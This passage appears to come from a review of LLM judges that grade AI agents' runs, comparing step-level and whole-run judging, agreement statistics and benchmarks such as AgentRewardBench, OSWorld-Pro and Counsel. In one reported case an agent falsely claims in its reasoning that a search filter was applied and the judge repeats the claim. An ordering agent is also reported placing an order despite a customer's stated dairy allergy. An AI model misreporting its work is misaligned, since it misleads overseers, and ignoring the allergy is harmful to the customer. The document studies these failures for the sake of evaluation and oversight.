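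Only a reversal, in which the edited version scores higher, would show that a judge actively over-rewards faulty work. *Time to REFLECT* reports the share of successes, $w$, but does not divide the failures into ties, $t$, and reversals, $r$. Some limits follow from the success rate alone. Suppose that a judge prefers the edited version no more often than the original, so that $r \le w$. Since the three shares add up to one,

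$$t \ge 1 - 2w.$$

This means that at least 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's pairs on reasoning faults, and all of Qwen3-32B's, were ties. For GPT-OSS-120B the lower limit on ties is only 9%, so it could have reversed nearly as many pairs as it got right. Mohammadi's paired discrimination corresponds to $w - r$, which for GPT-OSS-120B could be anywhere from −9 to +46 points. The study is therefore good evidence that judges often fail to distinguish the two versions, but it does not establish that they prefer faulty work. It also cannot measure leniency, because the judges never had to accept or reject anything.

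A tie may be the right result, since one verb error in a long report hardly justifies a lower score for the whole. But ties do matter when a developer uses the scores as training rewards, because the agent then gets the same reward for the faulty version as for the original.

### Separate scores for separate steps

The researchers then had four of the judges score single steps. Each judge read the research question, all earlier steps and one candidate step, and scored the candidate for relevance, quality and contribution. For reports, the judges scored a passage instead. The table shows success rates in percent. The figure before each arrow is for whole trajectories or reports, and the figure after it is for single steps or passages.

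| Judge | Reasoning, rubric | Reasoning, no rubric | Reports, rubric | Reports, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 → 20.0 | 3.6 → 25.7 | 14.5 → 34.0 | 10.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 → 21.4 | 0.0 → 34.3 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 14.5 → 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 → 55.7 | 22.9 → 56.4 | 38.0 → 55.3 | 32.0 → 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 → 55.4 | 25.0 → 55.7 | 32.5 → 56.9 | 12.5 → 23.2 |

Judges did better with the narrower format in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 34 points. The paper's main finding, that even the best judges stay below 55%, applies only to judging whole trajectories and whole reports. The two formats used different rubrics, which could account for some of the gain. But without a rubric, the prompts were much more alike and the gains on reasoning were at least as large.

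The researchers' explanation is that a single score for a long record dilutes a local fault. If a fault lowers the quality of one step in a 20-step run from 4 to 2, the average quality falls by only 0.1, and a judge that must answer in whole numbers will usually give the same score as before. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* reports a similar result for scientific papers, where flaws inserted into the research logic had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic systems wrote.

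However, part of the gain could come from more varied scores, since fewer ties raise the success rate even if the judge detects no more faults. On a ten-point scale, a judge that ignored the edit would succeed at most 45% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 56% on reasoning with this scale, which is hard to explain unless they detected some of the faults. The two Qwen3 models stayed below 45%, so their gains are harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B's rise from 0% to 34.3% may mean it noticed many more faults, or mainly that it stopped giving every run the same score.

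The test also seems to have made the task easier for the step judge than it would be in practice, because the candidate step was the edited one. An operator doesn't know where the fault is and has to have every step judged. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound step with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it rejects at least one of $T$ sound steps is

$$1 - (1-a)^T.$$

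If $a$ is 2%, a judge would find fault with 64% of sound 50-step runs. Averaging the step scores would avoid this but bring back the dilution.

Whole-trajectory judging had a disadvantage of its own, since the editors left all the later steps unchanged. A real agent that searched for the same experiment twice would probably end up with a thinner report, whereas the edited agent carries on as though it had run the right search. A judge that reads the whole record therefore sees fewer signs of the fault than it would in a real run. (Human step labels for computer-use agents avoid this problem, because the faults in those runs are real.)

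Ghafouri's judges, by contrast, did about equally well with or without an instruction to examine each step. But they accepted or rejected each run as a whole, and one tenfold overdose justifies rejection no matter how many other steps are sound. Dilution is probably a problem mainly when a judge has to reflect a small fault in a graded score, and less so when any serious fault is enough for rejection.

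### Faults that suit each format

The researchers also compared the formats by type of fault for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The narrower format worked better for repeated searches, and for missing evidence, poor expression and incomplete coverage in reports. Judging the whole worked better for shallow reflection and drift from the topic.

With a rubric, GPT-5.4 detected 16 of the 40 shallow reflections and 36 of the other 100 reasoning faults when it judged whole trajectories. When it judged single steps, it detected 78 of the 140 faults. The comparison by type suggests that it did no better on shallow reflections in that format. If so, it detected at least 62 of the other 100 faults, compared with 36 when it judged whole trajectories.

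A shallow reflection can look reasonable by itself. In one example, an agent is looking for studies of young men's colour preferences in clothing. In the original reflection, the agent notes that its first search was too broad and proposes better terms, while the edited version only restates what the agent is looking for. That restatement is accurate and on topic, so a judge scoring that step alone may find nothing wrong with it. Similarly, a passage that drifts can be sound in itself but fail to address the question.

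The paper's introduction and results section differ mainly in how they classify structural faults. In the introduction, step-by-step judging is said to have a particular advantage on large structural failures that require tracing across stages. In the results section, it is said to be better at detecting local faults, and whole-trajectory judging better at detecting global ones. The tables do not give step-by-step results for structural faults, but the only structural fault in the reasoning set is the repeated search, which is listed in the results section among the faults that step-by-step judging detects better. Both passages therefore favour step-by-step judging for this fault, and they differ over whether to call it local. A repeated search is partly local and partly structural, since it occurs in one step but is a fault only because of an earlier one. The step judge could recognise it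 because the prompt included all the earlier steps.

### Rubrics, comparisons and cost

Rubrics improved all four judges' performance on reports, by 4 to 34 points. Three of the four did better with a rubric and the whole report than with single passages and no rubric, so clear criteria can matter as much as the format. On reasoning, rubrics helped only GPT-5.4 as a whole-trajectory judge, by 14 points. In the other seven comparisons, they made little difference or hurt performance, and Qwen3-32B did 13 points worse with a rubric when it judged single steps. The researchers suggest that weaker judges cannot reliably apply several criteria while also tracing evidence through a long trajectory.

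Asking a judge to write a short analysis before scoring helped mainly when a strong judge used a rubric on a report. On trajectories the effect was mixed. Judges that compared the two versions side by side and reasoned before choosing had the highest success rates, but this setup was also among the most expensive. Direct comparison makes a small edit easier to notice because the rest of the two texts is identical. But a service that monitors an agent has only one version of each run, so it can't find faults this way.

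When an agent makes several attempts at a task, developers can have a judge pick the best one. In a test of this use, judges had to choose the original from a set that also contained four to seven faulty versions. Success rates fell, most of all for trajectories. Some drop was inevitable because the original now had to outscore every faulty version.

Higher-cost arrangements generally detected more faults, though trajectories gave less in return because they are long and hard to judge. Step-by-step judging adds to the cost because the judge reads the earlier steps again each time. If all steps are equally long, a whole-trajectory judge reads $T$ steps once, and a step judge reads

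$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

steps in total, which is $(T+1)/2$ times as much text. The factor is 10.5 for a 20-step run and 50.5 for a 100-step run. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the bill considerably, but the judge still has to write $T$ verdicts.

### Finding the first error in written mathematics

A judge can read the whole record once and still say which step is wrong. Researchers in mathematical reasoning have tested this since *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions that language models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first faulty step in each solution or labeled the solution sound. They looked only for the first error because it is debatable whether later steps that follow correctly from a wrong premise are wrong too.

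The judge receives the solution in numbered paragraphs and returns the number of the first faulty one, or −1 if there is none. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses a prompt of this kind. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds the right step and $b$ is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything. A lenient judge with $a = 20\%$ and $b = 95\%$ scores only 33, although the simple average of its two accuracies is 57.5%.

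The results from 2024 ranged from 5.1 for Llama 3.1-8B to 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, with GPT-4o at 61.9. A strong model could therefore find most first errors in one pass over the whole solution. However, the solutions averaged only five to nine steps, and a judge could check them without outside evidence. A judge of a research agent may have to compare a claim in one step with a source from thirty steps earlier.

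Among the solutions that reached the right final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to school arithmetic problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest set. Such steps are a problem for process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. Developers often label the training data by estimating how often a step leads to the right answer, but a faulty step can also lead there. The best of the five existing process reward models scored 42.1, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 56.5.

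Recent work mostly uses the benchmark to compare ways of building step judges. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared prompting a base model to act as a judge with training the same model to score steps without human labels. Training raised $F_1$ from 49.8 to 58.3 on the easiest problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on a large set of step labels still had the best overall result, while one trained on machine-generated substitutes for those labels did very badly.

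A judge could seem to locate errors by guessing where they usually occur, since many come early in a solution. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested for this with two fairly small judges. On faulty solutions to school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B found the first error 52.0% of the time and Mistral-Small-24B 48.5%, against 19.3% for a baseline that used only position. Both judges were clearly reading the steps. But the test included only faulty solutions, so it doesn't show how often they would have rejected sound solutions.

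Agent benchmarks have adopted the same task. In Agent Error Bench, a judge must find the earliest critical error in an agent's trajectory and, in a harder version, also identify the part of the agent responsible for it. *GPRM* (2026), which presents a new process reward model, uses this benchmark alongside *ProcessBench*.

### A separate question for each kind of error

Another way to narrow a judge's task is to split up the questions while still showing it the whole trajectory. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions on Chinese law. It sorts errors into 27 types in seven families. One family covers legal authority, such as citing an article that does not exist, and another covers tool use, such as misreading a search result. The judge gets a separate prompt for each family and reads the full trajectory each time. It gives a yes-or-no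 verdict on each item of a checklist and marks the passage responsible for any error.

Each checklist is specific to its question. A language model drafts the items on legal content from a verified answer, and legal experts then revise or remove items where necessary. In the kettle refund example, a checklist could have a separate line for the eligibility check, and the judge could still look for it anywhere in the run. The amount of reading is also more predictable than in step-by-step judging. With seven prompts, the judge reads the trajectory seven times regardless of its length, which is less text than a step judge reads when a run has more than 13 steps.

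To test the judge, three qualified legal experts labelled 1,395 of its decisions. Agreement was 86.90% between the judge and the experts, and 95.07% among the experts. The experts also reviewed 2,391 checklist items, for which agreement was 94.22% between the language model and the experts, and 91.00% among the experts.

These percentages include agreement by chance, which could be substantial because most kinds of error are absent from most runs. The judge flagged roughly 30% of the applicable kinds of legal error. If the experts flagged a similar share in the sample, chance alone would produce 58% agreement. Correcting for this would give about 0.69 for the judge and 0.88 for the experts, a wider gap than in the raw percentages, though this is only a rough estimate.

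Small error rates add up over a long checklist, as they do over a long run. If a judge wrongly flagged each of 27 kinds of error 5% of the time, independently, it would find something wrong with 75% of flawless runs. Zhou and colleagues report at least one error in 89% or more of the runs of every system they tested, and a legal error in, on average, 68% of the runs with a correct answer. The judge may have flagged some of those errors wrongly, and the agreement figures do not show whether it tended to flag too many errors or too few. The checks also do not compare the seven prompts with a single combined prompt, so they support the complete system but do not show that narrow questions improved it.

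### When both formats are worth the cost

A whole-trajectory judge is most likely to miss a small fault in one step, especially if it gives a graded score. A step judge can miss gradual drift and faults that only later events reveal. It may also have nothing to score when the fault is a missing step. For example, if a support agent stops before issuing a refund, every step it took may be sound, and only checking the complete run against the request will show that the work is unfinished.

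Whether to use both kinds of judge depends mainly on how much harm a missed fault does. Suppose a service handles 10,000 runs, of which 500 are faulty, and already has a whole-trajectory judge. Adding a step judge catches another 100 faulty runs but also rejects another 950 sound ones. If reviewing each of these 1,050 rejections takes 2 euros' worth of staff time and the step judge costs 50 cents a run, the service would pay an extra 7,100 euros, or 71 euros for each additional faulty run it catches. That is too much to prevent a wrong refund on a 40-euro kettle, but worth paying to prevent a tenfold overdose.

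Most of that bill is for judging steps that can do little harm. The service could use the step judge only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a payment or a medical order, and give it the full record up to that point. Suppose each run has one such action, judging it costs 5 cents, and the judge catches the same faults with the same false rejections. The cost would then fall to 26 euros per additional fault caught. Most of that would go to reviewing sound runs that were wrongly rejected, so reducing false rejections would save more than using a cheaper judge.

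## Comparisons of judges with human labels

A planted fault has an exact label, but real agents may fail in ways that no experimenter thought to plant. Mohammadi's step-checking judge, for example, did much worse on a real agent's early stops than on scripted ones. Researchers can instead collect runs from real agents, have people label which are sound, and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels.

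These labels take a long time to produce. In *Counsel*, reviewers needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a coding run, even though they only had to check errors that a judge had already flagged. Labelling a software-repair run from scratch takes about two hours, according to a figure *Counsel* cites from Deshpande and colleagues' TRAIL (2025), a collection of human-labelled agent runs. The step-by-step labels for 305 tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* took more than 5,000 hours.

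Human labels contain mistakes, and competent people can disagree about what counts as a fault. If an agent adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, one careful reviewer may call that progress and another may not. A judge's agreement with human labels should therefore be compared with how often people agree with each other, since even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with imperfect labels.

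### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the people give the same label. It can hide leniency when most items are alike, as it did in the study by Jain and colleagues. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people kept their own label frequencies but labelled items independently. Perfect agreement gives a $\kappa$ of 1. If people label 98 of 100 trajectories sound and a judge accepts all 100, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.98, so $\kappa$ is 0. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites AgentProcessBench, a benchmark of agents' steps that reports 89.1% raw agreement but a $\kappa$ of 0.767. These figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.53.

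However, $\kappa$ depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge. The next table shows $\kappa$ for the judge from the introduction, which accepts 95% of sound work and 40% of faulty work, when only the share of sound work changes.

| Share of work that is sound | Raw agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.5% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 0.55 |
| 98% | 94.3% | 0.27 |

Because of this, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits $\kappa$ for samples in which one label dominates and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These avoid the drop in the last row, but they also give high scores to a judge that accepts everything. With two labels, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$, which gives 0.89 for the judge in the last row and 0.96 for one that accepts all the work. AC1 also ranks the second judge higher. Reporting the acceptance rates for sound and faulty work separately is safer,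 and it also shows which way the judge errs, which no single measure of agreement can show.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement and $\kappa$ using about 541,000 verdicts that 21 judges from nine providers gave on single answers. The labels came from three benchmarks: 2,391 human preferences from MT-Bench, 350 JudgeBench pairs labeled for objective correctness, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs, each with one preferred answer.

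| Judge | MT-Bench, raw and $\kappa$ | JudgeBench, raw and $\kappa$ | RewardBench, raw and $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.511 | 96.4%, 0.841 | 95.6%, 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.489 | 95.6%, 0.875 | 94.3%, 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.465 | 66.4%, 0.283 | 89.2%, 0.769 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0%, 0.406 | 64.5%, 0.289 | 82.9%, 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded $\kappa$ by 34 to 41 points for every judge. By Norman and colleagues' own formula, chance explains only a small part of this gap, although they attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, so a raw agreement of 85% would give a $\kappa$ of 0.78, but the values they report are close to 0.5. A likelier explanation is that their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while their $\kappa$ seems to include them. RewardBench has no ties, and there chance explains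 nearly the whole gap. With chance agreement at 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6% would give a $\kappa$ of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90.

Llama 3.3 70B is within a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench but 30 points behind it on JudgeBench, so close agreement with people's preferences does not show that a judge can recognise a correct answer. Consistent judges can also be biased. Qwen3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, but it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. All three benchmarks use pairwise choices, so the study can't show whether any judge leans towards acceptance.

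### Experts, judges and rules on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested judges that accept or reject complete runs. It collected 1,302 runs from four agents on five benchmarks of web tasks, such as shopping, posting on forums and updating records in office software. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and recorded for each run whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. A second expert labelled one agent's runs on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

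The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the benchmarks' official checks, which are programs that apply fixed rules. Their main measure was precision, the share of accepted runs that were sound, so 100% minus precision is the share of accepted runs that were faulty. Recall, written $H$ here, is the share of sound runs that the judge accepted. These are the results for the official checks and five of the judges.

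| Evaluator | Accepted runs that were faulty | Sound runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 16.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, page outline | 30.2% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 30.6% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, page outline | 35.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, page outline | 38.5% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, summaries of page changes | 47.5% | 82.4% |

The page outline is the accessibility tree, a text description of the page that browsers build for screen readers. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were faulty. Calculating the share of all faulty runs that a judge accepted also requires the agents' success rate. For WebArena, the published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts.

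| Evaluator | Runs accepted | Sound runs accepted | Faulty runs accepted | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page outline | 151 of 310 | 106 of 119 (89%) | 45 of 191 (24%) | 0.62 |
| Official rules | 81 of 310 | 64 of 119 (54%) | 17 of 191 (9%) | 0.48 |

The agents' success rate was 38% according to the experts, 49% according to the judge and 26% according to the rules. In signal detection terms, the judge was somewhat lenient ($c \approx -0.26$) and the rules were strict ($c \approx 0.63$). The rules were also worse than the judge at telling successful runs from failed ones, with a $d'$ of about 1.44 against 1.95. Earlier tests of judges had often treated such rules as the correct answer, which would make a judge look more lenient than it was.

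The rules rejected many sound runs over details that did not matter. One question asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The rule accepted only the park's name, so an agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence would fail. *Counsel* gives a similar example from a coding benchmark, whose checker failed an agent for rounding prices to two decimal places, although the task gave no instructions about rounding.

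Even so, the rules are better for some purposes, such as selecting successful runs to train a new agent, where a developer may care more about excluding faulty runs than about losing sound ones. On WebArena, 21% of the runs the rules accepted were faulty, compared with 30% of those the judge accepted. This reason to prefer the rules doesn't apply to someone measuring how often an agent succeeds.

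The judge's leniency also varied between agents. On WebArena, it put Qwen2.5-VL's success rate at 52.6%, compared with the experts' 33.3%, and GPT-4o's at 50.0%, compared with the experts' 42.3%. It therefore ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, as the rules did, although the experts had put GPT-4o nine points ahead. This variation is a problem for corrections like that of Jain and colleagues, which assume that a judge's acceptance rates are the same for every model it grades. On WorkArena++, a set of harder office tasks, the judge instead underestimated the success rates of two of the four agents, including GPT-4o, which it put at 11.5% when the experts had found 18.4%.

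#### Side effects and repetition

A judge's leniency can depend on the question it is asked. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini, when given the page outline, caught 46% of the runs in which the agent had repeated itself, and 79% of its flags were correct, so it mostly erred by missing repetition. On side effects, it mostly erred by flagging runs that had none. It caught 71% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct. Flagging runs at random would have been correct about 6.5% of the time, since the published percentages fit 72 runs with side effects among the 1,106 in the test set.

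On the same runs and in the same reply, this judge was too lenient about success and repetition and too harsh about side effects, so a single measure of "positive bias" would not describe it well. The question about side effects was perhaps also the hardest to answer consistently, because it asks whether an action *could* have had unintended effects. The published agreement between experts covers only success.

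#### What misled the judges

The researchers also examined mistakes by a GPT-4o judge. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that the filter was applied. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run as successful.

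These cases resemble the effect that Cai and colleagues measured with written justifications, although a few chosen examples can't show how common it is. A test that varied the judge's inputs suggests that it relied heavily on the agent's own account. When GPT-4o Mini saw only the agent's reasoning and actions, its precision was 60.7%. Adding the final screenshot raised this to 64.5%, while adding both the screenshot and a page outline raised it only to 62.1%.

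All of these judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do much better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) adapts the same judging prompt to newer models, but its trajectories come from phone agents, so it can't show how much judges have improved on these web tasks.

### Labels for every step and subgoal

*OSWorld-Pro* has much finer labels than success on the whole task for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task has about nine subgoals that must be completed in order. For each step, annotators answered the same four questions as the judge: which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was feasible, whether the agent made progress, and whether the subgoal was completed. A reviewer independently labelled the same run before seeing the annotator's work, which gives an unusually good measure of human agreement. Agreement was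 nearly perfect on the subgoal pursued ($\kappa = 0.987$) and lower on feasibility (0.847) and progress (0.869).

The judge reads the whole run in one request and then labels every step. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests with hundreds of screenshots, so the results cover one model family. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. A judge that always gave the same answer would score below 50.

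| Labeller | Subgoal pursued | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

At maximum reasoning effort, the models identified the subgoal and its completion almost as well as a second person did, but they were much worse at recognising progress. Luna scored only slightly above what a judge could get by always giving the same answer. People also found progress harder to label, but they still agreed far more with each other than with any of the models.

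These scores do not show whether the judges credit progress that people do not. Macro-F1 falls both when a judge sees progress in a useless step and when it misses progress in a useful one. The error in the overall task score also does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Sol's estimate of how many subgoals an agent completed was off by 7 points on average, compared with 4 for a second person.

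The direction is known for feasibility. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible and Sol marked 5.1%, so it can have recognised at most about a third of them. Without reasoning, Sol marked 9.7%, which means that more thinking took it further from the human labels. It would be a mistake to call this leniency towards the agent, however. Suppose a subgoal requires a menu option that does not exist. A judge that believes the option exists may blame the agent for failing to find it. (The benchmark's published scores for agents avoid this problem by counting only subgoals that people marked as feasible.)

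Completion matters most when a developer only wants to know how far an agent got. Sol agreed with the annotators on the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, and a second person agreed with them on 95.6%. Judging the whole set cost about $250. Sol is therefore a reasonable substitute for people for this purpose, but the results for progress are a reason not to use it to reward single steps.

### Reviewing a judge's criticisms

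In *Counsel*, people reviewed the steps that a judge had flagged as errors instead of labeling the steps themselves. They decided whether each flag was right, marked the right step but gave a poor reason, or should not have been raised. The trajectories came from customer-service and data-analysis agents. On a shared sample of 15 trajectories, the three reviewers agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.78.

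| Judge | Steps flagged | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

About a quarter of each judge's flags marked a real error but explained it badly. This is a problem for developers who use the criticisms to repair the agent, but not for those who only count errors.

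With low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged 187 sound steps and found 266 real errors. With high effort, it wrongly flagged 68 and found 362. The extra reasoning therefore made the judge better at telling sound steps from faulty ones, not just more or less strict.

Nobody reviewed the steps that the judges left unflagged, so the data can't show whether a judge errs more towards acceptance or rejection. They do show the minimum number of errors that some judges missed. All three judges read the same runs, and GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning found 362 real errors, while Qwen3-235B found 216. Qwen3-235B therefore missed at least 146 of the 362, or 40%. It has the best record in the table on wrong flags, partly because it flagged so few steps.

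Two features of the set-up could distort the figures in opposite directions. The reviewers saw the whole run while the judge saw only the steps so far, so some of the judge's flags may look wrong only in hindsight. The reviewers also read the judge's argument before deciding, and a plausible criticism may have persuaded them to see an error they wouldn't have found on their own.

#### Do judges favour their own family?

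Researchers have often reported that models prefer their own output, and *Counsel* tests for this. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B each judged runs by Qwen3-235B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. A judge that favoured its own family should have flagged that family's steps less often, but no judge did so to a statistically significant degree.

The test for favouritism is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B than for Qwen3-235B, because the two agents were not equally good. All the judges found more errors in GPT-OSS-20B's runs, and a real difference in quality could have hidden some favouritism towards it. Wrong flags are better evidence, since they depend less on how many errors the agent made. On the customer-service runs, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning wrongly flagged 38 of Qwen3-235B's steps and 23 from its relative, GPT-OSS-20B. With low reasoning, the counts were 91 and 89. Qwen3-235B wrongly flagged 10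 of its own steps and 12 of GPT-OSS-20B's. Only the first difference suggests favouritism, and it is small enough to be chance.

*OSWorld-Pro* provides weaker evidence on whether judges favor their own model. Its GPT-5.6 Sol judge ranked four Claude models above GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent. *OSWorld-Pro* presents this as reassuring, but the judge may still have understated the Claude models' lead.

### When a program supplies the labels

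People can label a few thousand runs at most, so larger studies label them with programs and use people only to check the programs. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans for 3,808 synthetic office tasks, such as managing contracts or IT requests. Five models wrote the plans, which are lists of tool calls that were never executed. A program compared each plan with a reference plan and gave it four marks between 0 and 1, for the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and how much of the request the plan covered. The judges marked the same four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge's alignment score is 100% minus the average gap between its marks and the program's.

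Each request came in easy, medium and hard versions that shared the same reference plan. The hard versions were more ambiguous. Alignment fell as the requests became harder, and it fell about one and a half times as fast when the judge could not see the reference plan. Verma and colleagues report that alignment on hard requests without the reference plan was between 77% and 82% for all six judges, whatever their size. They describe this as a ceiling that a more capable judge cannot overcome.

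The ceiling depends more on the plans than on the judges. Averaged over the five planning models, every judge's alignment was between 78% and 80%. Alignment varied more by planning model, from about 70% for the weakest to 84% for one of the strongest, with little difference between judges. This pattern would be expected if the judges gave nearly everything full marks, because the alignment of a judge that always gave 1 would equal the program's average mark for the plans. The prompt encouraged full marks by making 1 the default. Changing the default to 0.5 raised the average alignment over the six judges most for the weaker planning models.

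| Model that wrote the plans | Alignment, default mark 1 | Alignment, default mark 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.6% | 76.2% |

Without a reference, the errors lean towards acceptance, at least for weak planning models, partly because of the instructions. The new default made little difference for the three stronger planning models, which the researchers take as evidence that the difficulty of the requests sets the limit. Some of that difficulty may come from the reference, because an ambiguous request can have several reasonable plans and the program rewards only one.

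Showing judges the reference plan improved the alignment of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B with human labels, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The loss was mainly in the scores for order, where these two judges tended to err towards rejection, penalising plans that did the same work in a different sequence.

Verma and colleagues conclude that such judges anchor on the reference. They tested this by substituting the reference plan from an unrelated task. QwQ-32B performed about as well as it had with no reference, so it apparently identified the plan as irrelevant. On medium and hard requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment was the same whether it had the wrong plan or the right one. If it had been anchoring on the plan's contents, the unrelated plan should have lowered its alignment more. The mere presence of a reference may have made it stricter, much as the presence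 of an earlier score did in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

A structured prompt with a separate rubric for each quality helped more than any other change, but not reliably. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B and could see the reference plan, the structured prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B judged plans by SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Letting QwQ-32B reason before answering changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. A panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge.

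The program only approximated human judgment. One person marked 120 of the hard plans and agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks, but with only 82.5% of its marks for arguments, because the program penalised extra arguments that were valid and harmless. Among the judges, QwQ-32B was closest to the program when it could see the reference plan, but against the human marks it came fourth and GPT-OSS-120B came first.

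## Audits of judges in working systems

An audit checks the verdicts of a judge that developers already rely on, whereas the comparisons with human labels tested how well a judge graded a fixed collection of runs. An audit can find problems that a test of the judge alone would miss, because a working system also has software that prepares the record for the judge and acts on the verdict.

### An ordering agent for a coffee brand

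Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, audited the judge built into a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, applies dietary restrictions and places the order once the customer confirms. The audit covered the agent's service for a Singapore coffee brand with English- and Mandarin-speaking customers. The audited conversations came from a test program, not from live orders. Most had five to nine customer messages, and the program was designed to favour difficult cases such as cancellations and complicated diets.

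The judge reads each transcript and gives a pass or fail on three qualities: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the service. It can also note a suspected bug. A separate program, the gate, issues the verdict that can block a release.

An analyst read the full transcripts and tool calls to establish defects independently of the judge, and recorded a pattern only if the same behaviour recurred. In the largest batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each finding. This process confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems and refuted 22.

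In the first batch, the automated system had captured two of the nine patterns the analyst found (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The "one in five" in the title is a pooled estimate of about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a rough guide.

These figures are hard to interpret as the judge's own miss rate. The second batch (conversations 166 to 265) includes all of the first (166 to 196), so if the gate failed none of the second, it presumably didn't catch the two patterns in the first. Those patterns more likely came from a ledger that automatically records the judge's low scores. Zhang and colleagues also describe the 23 defects as confirmed "in the ledger", so the judge may have found some of them itself.

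#### A dairy allergy

In one of the conversations that passed, the customer asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The safe response is to check the allergy against the dairy items in the cart before placing the order. Zhang and colleagues list the agent's handling of such cases as a safety defect.

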